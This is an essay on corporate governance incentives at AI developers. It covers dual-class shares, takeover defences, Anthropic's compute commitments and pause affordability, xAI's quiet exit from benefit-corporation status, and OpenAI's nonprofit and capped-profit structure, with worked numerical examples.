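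Suppose a sound company is worth 100 and reports normal earnings. Its managers could spend heavily on something that lowers this year's earnings but raises the company's true value to 110. Weak companies worth 70 report the same low earnings, and shareholders think half the companies with low earnings are weak, so if its managers did this, shareholders would value the sound company at (110 + 70) / 2 = 90. A buyer who has studied the company closely and knows it is worth 110 could then offer 95. The shareholders would accept what looks like a premium of 5, but they would lose 15 by selling.

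Let p be the chance of such a bid. Shareholders end up with 110 − 15p on average if the managers invest and 100 if they don't, so even managers who care only about their shareholders will drop the investment if p is above two-thirds. Managers who also want to keep their jobs, and count losing them as a further loss of 10, compare 110 − 25p with 100 and drop the investment if p is above 0.4. A rule that blocks hostile bids reduces p to zero, so both kinds of manager invest.

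Stein found that the size of the problem depends on shareholders' beliefs, the buyer's inside information and how much managers want to keep control. In the example, if shareholders think a well-informed buyer wouldn't overpay, they will hold out for more than 95, and the problem shrinks. The problem grows if shareholders instead assume that sound companies never make this kind of investment, because they will then value any company with low earnings at 70.

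Managers can be short-sighted even without a takeover threat. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a later model in which managers may give up good investments to raise current earnings, even though investors aren't fooled. Suppose investors assume that every company has inflated its earnings by 5, and subtract 5 from whatever it reports. A company that earns 50 and reports 50 gets credit for only 45, so its managers cut a useful investment in order to report 55. Investors then value current earnings correctly, but the company has still lost the investment. Founders with a majority of the votes are safe from a hostile buyer, but they may still feel this pressure if they own shares, pay staff in shares or expect to sell more shares.

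### Safety spending is easy to cut

Safety work fits Stein's argument well. A long test programme adds expenses to this year's accounts or delays a launch, while its benefit may be preventing an accident. Investors can't count prevented accidents, so they may struggle to tell a careful developer from a slow one. In Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the software entrepreneur Lucas Wyland Walter said Anthropic would have to convince investors that safety helps its business and doesn't just slow its growth. He thought it could, because companies that use AI for important decisions will pay for systems they can trust.

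But Stein's argument covers only safety work that eventually pays shareholders, for example by preventing lawsuits or keeping customers. Investors who could see the value of that work would stop punishing it, so better disclosure would help. Suppose instead that a delay costs shareholders $10 million and saves the public $50 million. Better-informed investors might object to this delay even more, because they would know what they were giving up. Protection from investors would then help the public only if the company's leaders were willing to give up shareholders' money for the public's benefit.

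### The same votes protect a cautious founder and a reckless one

Suppose a new model fails a safety test, and investors, fearing lawsuits, want a three-month delay to fix it. A cautious founder wants twelve months, and a reckless one wants to release it immediately. Both need voting control to be sure of getting their way, while a founder who agreed with the investors would not. An outsider who sees a founder insist on control can therefore suspect that he expects to disagree with investors or likes being in charge, but can't tell whether he would be more careful than they are.

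Investors may well be more cautious than founders. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company would lose money on its other holdings if an AI accident damaged the economy. A founder whose wealth and reputation depend on one company may be more willing to take risks.

Supervoting shares are also a poor signal because they cost a careless founder and a careful one about the same. In the earlier example of a safety restriction, the careless developer lost 10 by adopting it and the careful one lost 2. A founder who keeps extra votes may have to accept a lower price for the shares he sells, but that discount isn't obviously larger for a careless founder.

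Many companies now go public with more than one class of share. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 37 among the 90 companies that listed in the US in 2025, or 41%. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. The average for all companies since 1980 is about 10%. Supervoting shares usually carry ten votes each, according to Renaissance Capital, though those of the ticket seller StubHub carry 100.

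Some other defences are so common that they can hardly distinguish one company from another. A company with a classified board elects its directors in groups in different years, so a hostile buyer usually has to win two annual votes to gain a majority. Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025) reports that 88% of the 225 companies surveyed by the law firm Cooley adopted one when they listed. If 40% of companies are careful and all of those have classified boards, seeing such a board raises the probability that a company is careful only from 40% to about 45% (0.40 / 0.88).

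### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet had 5,824 million Class A shares, 836 million Class B shares and 5,456 million Class C shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Class B shares make up 7% of all shares but carry 8,360 million of the 14,184 million votes, or about 59%. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52% of the votes. The proposal asks for one vote per share, but the founders can defeat it on their own if they vote together.

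Mark Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta by himself. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, with 92% of the company's votes between them, took part in its annual meeting in May. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had about two-thirds of the votes at the meeting and 61% of all votes. A similar proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* attributes more than 61% to Zuckerberg. An outsider who wants to predict Meta's decisions should therefore study him closely. At Alphabet, an outsider has to consider two founders, who could disagree, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who runs the company while they support him.

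SpaceX also listed with a dual-class structure. Amato's *SpaceX-led IPO boom forces governance into focus* treats the company's unequal voting rights as a test of shareholder democracy. If Elon Musk ever earns his Mars award, the extra votes that come with it would increase his influence further.

Anthropic's co-founders also hold a majority of ordinary votes. Few people who follow the industry would say that Page, Zuckerberg, Musk and Dario Amodei share a view of AI risk, yet an outsider could not distinguish their views from their voting rights alone. Voting rights are more useful for deciding whose record to examine. If a founder can outvote everyone, evidence of how he behaved when caution required a major sacrifice is much more informative than his investors' opinions.

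### What happened at other protected companies

Economists have studied whether protection makes managers worse at their jobs, mostly by looking at profits and share prices. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) gave about 1,500 large US companies one point for each of 24 provisions that weaken shareholders' rights. An investor who bought the companies with five points or fewer and bet against those with 14 or more would have earned about 8.5% a year during the 1990s, after adjustment for standard risk factors.

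Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell traced this pattern to six of the provisions in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, published in 2009. They were:

- classified boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- supermajority votes for mergers
- supermajority votes for charter amendments
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover
- poison pills, which boards can adopt at will to dilute a hostile buyer's stake

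Companies with more of these provisions had lower market values relative to their assets, and lower returns between 1990 and 2003. The other 18 showed no clear link to either.

In 2013, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang reported that the link to returns had disappeared between 2000 and 2008, and argued that investors had learned to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. Once investors expect a protected company to perform poorly, they pay less for its shares at the outset, so they don't suffer low returns afterwards. Protected companies still had lower valuations and weaker operating results. It is hard to tell how much of this the defences caused, because managers of struggling companies have more reason to adopt them.

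State takeover laws seemed to offer a cleaner test. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed laws that made it harder for a hostile buyer to merge with a company after acquiring a large stake. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan compared factories owned by companies incorporated in those states with factories owned by other companies, before and after the laws passed. Many factories were in a different state from the one where their owner was incorporated, so the comparison could account for local economic conditions. After the laws passed, wages rose, companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. The managers seemed to care more about avoiding difficult decisions than about expanding their companies.

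Later work casts doubt on this test. Catan and Kahan argued in 2016 that the laws added little protection, because boards could already use poison pills. In 2018, Karpoff and Wittry pointed out that a law's effect depends on a company's existing defences, other state laws and court rulings, and that some companies had lobbied for the laws. When they accounted for these problems, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

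Even if the quiet-life result is right, it may not apply to AI founders, who don't look like people in search of a quiet life. Where it does apply, a manager who avoids trouble might be slow to launch a risky model, but he might also be slow to overrule a product team that wants to launch it. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, note that venture-backed, founder-led companies account for much of the recent growth in unequal voting rights. They think this challenges the view that unequal voting rights mainly entrench founders, and suggest that protecting a founder's vision may have value. Whether the public benefits depends on what that vision is.

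Recent returns look better for founder control. In Ritter's data on listings from 1980 to 2024, dual-class technology companies beat similar companies by an average of 18.6 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. But nearly half of the dual-class technology companies listed after 2014, compared with 7% of the single-class ones, so the comparison partly reflects different periods. Founders of the most sought-after companies are also best placed to demand extra votes, so dual-class companies may have been stronger from the start. Even a perfect comparison of shareholders' returns would reveal little about safety, because a company that cut tests and avoided any consequences could still have high returns.

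### Bills that investors' votes can't remove

Founders who control the votes still have to pay suppliers and repay lenders. Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) that debt can discipline managers who would otherwise do as they liked with free cash flow, the money left after a company has funded every project that is worth its cost to shareholders. Managers can break a promise to pay this money out as dividends. But if they borrow and give the proceeds to shareholders, they have to meet the repayments or risk bankruptcy. Debt therefore leaves them less money for projects that shareholders wouldn't choose, such as unprofitable precautions.

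Contracts for computing power can have a similar effect. Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. About $69.8 billion of this was due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. By 10 November, total commitments had risen to $900.9 billion and the amount due within 12 months to $70.7 billion, with payments running until 2045, Observer reports.

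Anthropic could avoid only some of these payments by using less computing power. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the following terms for the five largest deals with stated amounts.

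| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

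### How long could Anthropic afford to stop selling?

Anthropic's listing gave it much more money to draw on if it stopped all sales because it thought its models were unsafe. It received $91.6 billion from the public offering and about $26 billion from a private sale of shares to technology companies, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Fees were small, so it probably kept about $117 billion, which brings the total available to roughly $249 billion.

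Anthropic also has to pay its staff and cover other costs. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $0.57 billion, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.8 billion, or 58% of revenue. At that rate, the remaining $7.7 billion comes to about $31 billion a year.

The commitments will probably grow after the first year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals above will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

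| Costs during a complete sales pause | Without the listing money | With the listing money |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments only, at $70.7 billion a year | 22 months | 42 months |
| Commitments plus $31 billion a year of other costs | 16 months | 29 months |
| The same, but with commitments of $103 billion a year after the first year | 15 months | 25 months |

Anthropic could probably go about two years without sales, or a little over one year without the listing. This estimate leaves out some ways it could last longer. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX deal, which accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion, or let other companies use its spare capacity. Some of its other costs are payments to sales partners, which would fall along with sales, or share-based pay, which uses no cash. It also had nearly $15 billion in available credit at the end of September, according to figures in UA.News'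 *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Two years also looks optimistic because the sum excludes interest, new commitments and the taxes on employees' shares that Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists among the uses of the proceeds. Lenders and suppliers might also demand better terms. Anthropic can already cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. A long pause could therefore make this borrowing more expensive when Anthropic needed it most.

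Holding back one new model while continuing to sell older ones would be much cheaper. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. If sales stayed at that level and costs followed the last row of the table, Anthropic's shortfall would be about $21 billion in the first year and $53 billion a year after that, and its $249 billion would last about five years. But sales might fall, because customers who pay by use provide 79% of revenue and could move to a rival with a better model.

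Lack of cash would therefore be a weak excuse for releasing a dangerous model in 2026 or 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it. Money from the listing also gives its leaders more freedom than borrowing would, because shareholders can't demand repayment.

The commitments still reveal something about what the leaders expected. Like Schelling's house buyer, who made a bet that he would lose if he paid too much, Anthropic has signed contracts that become very expensive if it stops growing. Leaders who expected to hold back models for years would have had good reason to sign smaller or more flexible contracts. But leaders who believed they had to stay near the front of the industry to influence it might have signed the same contracts and still be willing to stop for a serious danger.

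Amodei's public position fits the second description fairly well. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not do this alone, because it wants the rest of the industry to slow down too. If every developer slowed down, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount, but it would lose fewer customers to rivals than if it slowed down alone.

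## Why do governance features that are cheap to change say little?

Anthropic can leave most of its large computing contracts only after a default or a serious breach. Companies can undo many governance features far more easily, and the best-studied example is the poison pill. A typical pill takes effect when a hostile buyer's stake passes a set threshold, and lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares at half price. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, and a buyer acquires 20 of them. If the other shareholders buy one new share at 5 for each share they own, the company has 180 shares and is worth 1,400. The buyer's stake shrinks from 20% to 11% and its value falls from 200 to about 156, a loss that would deter most buyers.

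*Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill* (Coates 2000) argues that lacking a poison pill doesn't make a company easier to take over, because nearly every company has a "shadow pill" that its board could adopt at any time. An earlier draft, *The Contestability of Corporate Control* (Coates 1999), gives the details. Adopting or cancelling a pill takes only a board vote. At a large company, lawyers can keep the documents ready and directors can meet by conference call, so the board can adopt a pill in one business day. Smaller companies may need longer, but US securities and antitrust law delays a bid long enough for them to act. A few companies have charters that stop the board from adopting a pill. In 2020, when the pandemic pushed share prices down, dozens of US companies adopted pills, mostly for a year.

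The absence of a poison pill reveals almost nothing about a company's exposure to takeover, because its board can adopt one quickly. Adoption reveals little more. Coates thought investors would take it as a hint that the managers were ready to resist a bid, which could be good or bad news depending on whether investors already trusted them. Many boards adopt pills simply because their lawyers recommend it. Jarrell and Ryngaert's 1986 study of 245 adoptions found that share prices fell so little on average that the drop could have been chance. Coates disclosed that he used to be a partner at the law firm credited with inventing the pill, but anyone can check that boards can adopt one quickly.

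Researchers have gone wrong by counting takeover defences without asking what they add. In *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, Catan and Kahan argue that state takeover laws hardly matter when boards can use poison pills. They re-examined three studies and found that problems such as omitted variables and large-scale coding errors affected the results of each. An outsider who scores AI developers by counting safety committees and published principles could also fail to ask what these add.

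### When a feature holds

A governance feature that gets in its owner's way will last only if

F + p × R > G

where F is the formal cost of reversal (votes, consents and legal exposure), p is the chance that outsiders notice, R is the reputational loss if they do, and G is the gain from reversing. For a poison pill, F is a few hours of directors' and lawyers' time.

In the earlier example of a safety restriction, being believed careful raised a developer's payoff by 6, and keeping the restriction lowered it by 2 for the careful developer and by 10 for the careless one. Suppose instead that a careless developer can drop the restriction at a loss of 1 after it has gained the 6, perhaps in the form of signed recruits or a softened law. It comes out 5 ahead, so all careless developers will adopt the restriction and then drop it. An observer's confidence that a developer adopting the restriction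 is careful falls back to 40%.

If only a quarter of careless developers can leave this cheaply, the observer's confidence on seeing the restriction is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 73%.

The observer can make a better estimate by checking each company's documents for an easy exit from the restriction. If a quarter of careful developers have such an exit, the observer should be 100% confident that a company is careful if it adopts the restriction without the exit, and only 40% confident if it adopts the restriction with it. The 73% is a weighted average of these two figures.

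The chance that outsiders notice a change matters as much as the formal cost of making it. Suppose dropping a restriction costs a developer 1 in votes and lawyers, and the developer loses another 12 in reputation if outsiders find out. Its total loss is then 13 if they find out, but only 1 if they don't.

| Chance of being noticed | Expected cost of leaving | Would a careless developer adopt the restriction? | Would it keep one it already had? |
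|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes, and then drop it | No |
| 50% | 1 + 6 = 7 | No | No |
| 100% | 1 + 12 = 13 | No | Yes |

At 50%, leaving the restriction costs 7, which is more than the 6 a careless developer would gain by adopting it, so the restriction still works as a signal. But it doesn't work as a commitment, because if careless successors replaced the careful founders who adopted it, they would pay the 7 to save 10. A feature can therefore be good evidence about the people who chose it but poor evidence about what the company will do under different leaders.

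A careful developer saves only 2 by dropping the restriction, so it keeps it in all three cases. Features that are easy to reverse tend to last at the companies that need them least.

### Why growth weakens a fixed penalty

Suppose a developer has promised to pay $50 million if it releases a model that failed an outside test, and that releasing the model would raise the company's value by 2%. If the company is worth $1 billion, the release adds $20 million, so the penalty is enough to prevent it. At $2.5 billion, the gain equals the penalty. At $1.1 trillion, roughly what Anthropic's issued shares were worth at its offer price, the release adds $22 billion, or 440 times the penalty.

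Reputational losses probably grow with the company, since a larger one has more customers and staff to lose. Formal penalties mostly don't grow with it, though a board could fix this by setting them as a percentage of the company's shares. Otherwise, a promise that was convincing when the company was small may later need new evidence to support it, even if its wording hasn't changed.

A shareholder vote doesn't have a fixed price, but it has a similar weakness because shareholders will be more willing to approve the reversal the more it would raise the value of their shares.

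### Contracts that rivals can't see

Rival developers also try to work out each other's incentives, and some of the most relevant terms are in managers' contracts. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) asked how owners would pay their managers if rivals could read the contracts. Suppose two companies make the same product at a cost of 30 a unit, and the price is 60 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each company sells 10 units at a price of 40 and makes a profit of 100.

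One owner now announces that his manager's bonus will depend 75% on profit and 25% on revenue. This makes the manager care less about costs, so the rival expects him to produce more and cuts its own output. The first company sells 15 units and earns 112.5, while the rival sells 7.5 and earns 56.25. The owner has gained by paying his manager to want something other than profit. (If both owners try it, each company earns only 72.)

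But the rival has to believe the announcement. Once the rival has cut its output to 7.5 units, the first owner could earn more, about 126.6, by selling 11.25 units. He can secretly go back to paying the manager on profit alone and share some of the extra 14 with him. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied contracts that rivals can't see. If an owner can align his manager's interests with his own at no cost, a secret contract changes nothing. The rival ignores the announcement, and both companies go back to selling 10 units and earning 100. Katz found exceptions where aligning those interests is costly, for instance because the manager dislikes risk.

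An AI developer that wants to look restrained rather than aggressive has the same difficulty. Suppose its board announces that the chief executive will forfeit his shares if he releases a new model within six months, hoping that a rival will pause too. If the rival pauses, the developer can take the rival's customers by releasing early, so the board has a reason to waive the forfeit, and the chief executive is unlikely to object. A rival that foresees this will not pause, even if the announcement was sincere. The board could make the commitment more credible by giving the right to enforce the forfeit to someone who would lose by waiving it.

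Private information can make such a contract harder to renegotiate. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988), Dewatripont showed that a contract with an outsider, such as a labour union, can influence competitors even if the two sides are free to change it later, provided one side knows something the other doesn't. A union that receives an offer to rewrite its contract may wonder why the company wants the change, and hold out for more than the company will pay. The old terms then survive, although both sides might have gained from new ones. It is hard to say how often this would protect a safety promise, since a board and a chief executive who meet every week may know most of the same things.

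Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even when nobody renegotiates, slight errors in what a rival observes can destroy the advantage of moving first if players choose their moves without randomising. Suppose a rival sees a developer's choice correctly 99% of the time. If the rival is certain that the developer has adopted the six-month rule, it will treat any report to the contrary as an error and pause regardless. The developer then gains nothing by adopting the rule, so the rival was wrong to be certain. However, Van Damme and Hurkens showed in 1997 that if players do randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. Developers mostly learn about each other through press reports, departing staff and partial disclosures, which are far less accurate than the 99% in this example. This is a good reason to prefer promises that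 an outsider can verify directly.

### Whose agreement does a reversal take?

Formal reversal costs vary a great deal, and the table ranks common features from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Feature | Who normally has to agree | How it can still give way |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board, or managers to whom it has delegated the matter | One meeting can end it |
| Bylaw | The board or the shareholders, often either one alone | The board may not need a vote |
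| Charter provision | The board and a shareholder vote | Shareholders may profit from the change, or founders may hold most of the votes |
| Right of a separate class of shares | That class, in a vote of its own | Its holders may accept something in return |
| Condition agreed with a regulator | The regulator | Officials change, and may know less than the company |
| Statute | The legislature | Companies can lobby, or move to another state |

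Most developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, are at or near the top of the table, and developers have revised them repeatedly. Bylaws can be a little stronger when shareholders write them. *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux* (2002) quotes the legal scholar Ronald Gilson's argument that bylaws adopted by shareholders could largely, though not entirely, return to shareholders the decision on takeover offers that poison pills had given to boards.

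Supervoting shares are harder to undo. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies because they are incorporated there, normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would damage its special rights, so founders who own the class can block the change. Coates left such shares out of his argument about poison pills because companies usually adopt supervoting shares to rule out hostile bids.

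OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which also removed the cap on investors' profits, is an example of a regulator's consent. It followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI said it made several changes as a result, in a statement carried in MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025). This is the company's own flattering account, but the attorneys general clearly had some power to delay or reshape the plan, and they had no shares that would gain value if they gave way.

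The ranking is only a rough guide, because much depends on what the people who must consent to a change would gain from it. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can change an ordinary charter provision almost as easily as a board policy. A veto offers more protection when its holder would lose from the change, or at least would not profit from it.

### Delaware made it easier to leave public benefit status

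Even a statutory rule can change quickly. Until 2020, Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a public benefit corporation to get approval from holders of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock before deleting the public benefit provisions from its charter. The same threshold applied to merging into a company without matching provisions, which prevented corporations from using a merger to avoid the rule.

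Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) lowered the shareholder vote needed to give up public benefit corporation status to a majority. It also lowered the vote needed to adopt the status to a majority, which was the more popular change. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a law firm's summary, presents the amendment as good for public benefit corporations. Easier entry may well have produced more of them. But the status became weaker evidence of a company's incentives, because shareholders could now give it up more easily. The bill went from introduction to the governor's signature in 41 days, and only one legislator voted against it.

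If founders hold 55% of the votes, the new rule lets them leave without anyone else's support, whereas the old rule required the support of holders of almost another 12%. The change also matters at a company with no dominant shareholder. Both thresholds count all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, the old rule required 83% of those shares to be in favour, while the new rule requires just over 62.5%.

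A company can still write a two-thirds vote requirement into its own charter, and Delaware law then requires the same two-thirds vote to remove it. Adding the rule is more informative now than before 2020, when every Delaware public benefit corporation was subject to it, because the company is choosing to give up an easier exit. An outsider also needs to know whether shareholders other than the founders hold more than a third of the votes, because founders with 70% would lose nothing by adopting the rule.

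### How xAI dropped its status without telling anyone

Elon Musk's xAI shows how long a reversal can go unnoticed. The company was formed as an ordinary for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's online business register. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI amended its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to publish a yearly report on its public impact.

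In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its public benefit status, without announcing it. Outsiders went on believing for more than a year that the company still had that status. In January 2025 Strether, in *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal that xAI*, wondered why xAI's chatbot didn't mention the status, which had ended eight months earlier. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations in May of that year. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI itself told the court in November 2024 and again in May 2025 that it was a Nevada benefit corporation.

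The change became public in August 2025, fifteen months after xAI made it, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) published what it had found in the company's Nevada corporate records. No regulator, journalist or opposing lawyer seems to have made the change public before then, although the records were open to all of them. The yearly reports might have given an earlier clue if anyone had been expecting the next one.

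In the reversal condition, F and p were probably both small. A private company with few shareholders can amend its charter easily, and a filing in a state register attracts no attention by itself. The case doesn't show how much xAI gained by giving up benefit corporation status. Directors of a benefit corporation have so much discretion that the status may hardly have constrained them. If so, saving even a little paperwork could have been reason enough to give it up.

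xAI did have something to gain from appearing to keep the status. Reuters' *Elon Musk testifies at trial that OpenAI's nonprofit status gave it 'halo'* reports that Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI had used its nonprofit status to reassure the public while its for-profit arm became the main event. He was suing OpenAI and had every reason to put it this way, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. A reassuring legal form is valuable, and a company can go on enjoying the value after it has abandoned the form, for as long as nobody checks.

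One case can't quite establish LASST's conclusion that the public benefit form is "not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems", at OpenAI or anywhere else. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures give power to others besides ordinary shareholders, and far more people watch them. The case does show that an outsider should check the current charter rather than rely on a description of it, even one the company gave a court. Delaware public benefit corporations are no easier to monitor. Goodwin notes that they only have to send their benefit reports to stockholders and that an outside evaluation is optional. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), so outsiders who want to know what binds xAI now have to look at SpaceX's governance too.

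### In defence of rules that can change

Developers still have good reasons to keep some governance features easy to change. Coates thought those in control of a company normally benefit from keeping some flexibility, because the company and its surroundings will probably change in ways that nobody can foresee. AI safety rules are especially likely to go out of date. A charter that required a particular test in 2023 might by now force a developer to spend months on a test that every model passes, and shareholders might take another year to remove the requirement.

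Suppose a rule does 5 units of good if it still makes sense and 8 units of harm if it has become outdated, and there is a 30% chance that it will become outdated. If nobody can change the rule, it is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1 on average. If leaders can change it, careful ones will drop it only when it is outdated, which makes it worth 3.5 on average, while careless ones will drop it either way, which makes it worth nothing. The flexible rule is therefore better if there is more than a 31% chance that the leaders are careful. An observer who is 40% confident that they are careful should narrowly prefer it. If an outdated rule did only 4 units of harm, the permanent rule would be worth 2.3, and the observer would need to be about 66% confident to prefer the flexible one.

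So the people who trust a developer's leaders least have the most reason to want rigid rules, even though they will have to accept some bad ones. One compromise is to allow changes only with the consent of someone with different interests, or of more shareholders than usual. The rules for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its directors, include "failsafe" provisions of this general sort. According to the Future of Life Institute, these let stockholders change the arrangement by supermajorities that rise as the trust's power grows.

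Reversible promises can also hold because a company has to deal with the same people again. Suppose a developer would gain 10 once by breaking a promise, while being trusted is worth 3 in each later year, and there is an 80% chance each year that the relationship continues. The future trust is worth 3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 12, which is more than 10, so the developer keeps its word. If the chance is 70%, the trust is worth 7 and the developer breaks its promise. Leaders who think one company will soon win a decisive lead may see little value in being trusted ten years from now. A model powerful enough to provide such a lead is also one that outsiders would most want them to hold back.

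The calculation assumes that outsiders notice the broken promise at once. If they take a year to notice, the developer keeps their trust for that year and loses only 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, which is less than the 10 it gains. A one-year delay is therefore enough to make the developer break a promise it would otherwise have kept. xAI's change stayed hidden for more than a year.

Outsiders learn something about a developer when they see whether it keeps a rule under pressure. Suppose that under pressure careless developers drop a rule 90% of the time, and careful ones drop it 20% of the time because the rule really is outdated. An observer who starts out 40% confident that a developer is careful should fall to about 13% after seeing it drop the rule, or rise to about 84% after seeing it keep the rule. A promise that is easy to reverse is therefore weak evidence at first, but becomes stronger each time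 the company has a good reason to break it and doesn't. The observer needs to know that the pressure was real, because a rule the company never had reason to drop hasn't been tested.

Reversals can be hard to interpret even when they are public. Coates's survey includes a 1983 study by Linn and McConnell, in which share prices fell by an average of 3.6% at 49 companies that removed takeover defences from their charters. If defences mainly protect bad managers, the prices should have risen. Investors may have thought the defences were useful, or they may have taken the removal as a sign of something else, and a sample of 49 is not enough to tell which.

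A warning is most useful while outsiders still have time to act on it. US rules normally require a listed company to report a change to its charter or bylaws within four business days, so a change like xAI's would be much harder to hide at Anthropic now that its shares trade on Nasdaq. The requirement doesn't usually cover the documents of a listed company's subsidiaries, and it doesn't apply to OpenAI while it remains private. Outsiders still have to keep checking state records for changes at those companies.

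## Has OpenAI's nonprofit control proved binding?

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015, so outsiders have had more than ten years to watch what happened to that control as the company needed more money. In that time OpenAI has set up a for-profit company, dismissed and rehired its chief executive, and reorganised its ownership after talks with two state attorneys general. Only some of the original safeguards survived.

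### A charity with no owners

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. It aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, its directors chose their own successors, and its early supporters promised $1 billion in donations.

US law doesn't let a charity hand its profits to its founders, so anyone who mainly hoped to get rich would have given up a great deal by choosing this form. In Spence's terms, the choice was a good signal that the founders weren't after money. It was a weaker signal of caution, because a reckless founder would also want the freedom it gave. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, the founders chose this form partly to have complete control over the technology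 without a duty to maximise profit.

The founders also left themselves discretion in the legal documents. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" but didn't define when that was, so a breach would have been hard to prove. Few people could have sued, because normally only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over its directors' duties.

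### The capped-profit company

The directors soon decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they moved the staff and research into a new for-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Most board members could not hold shares in the new company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the warning given to all investors that they should think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that the mission took precedence over profit.

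OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so if the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, and press reports put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion investment at 20 times.

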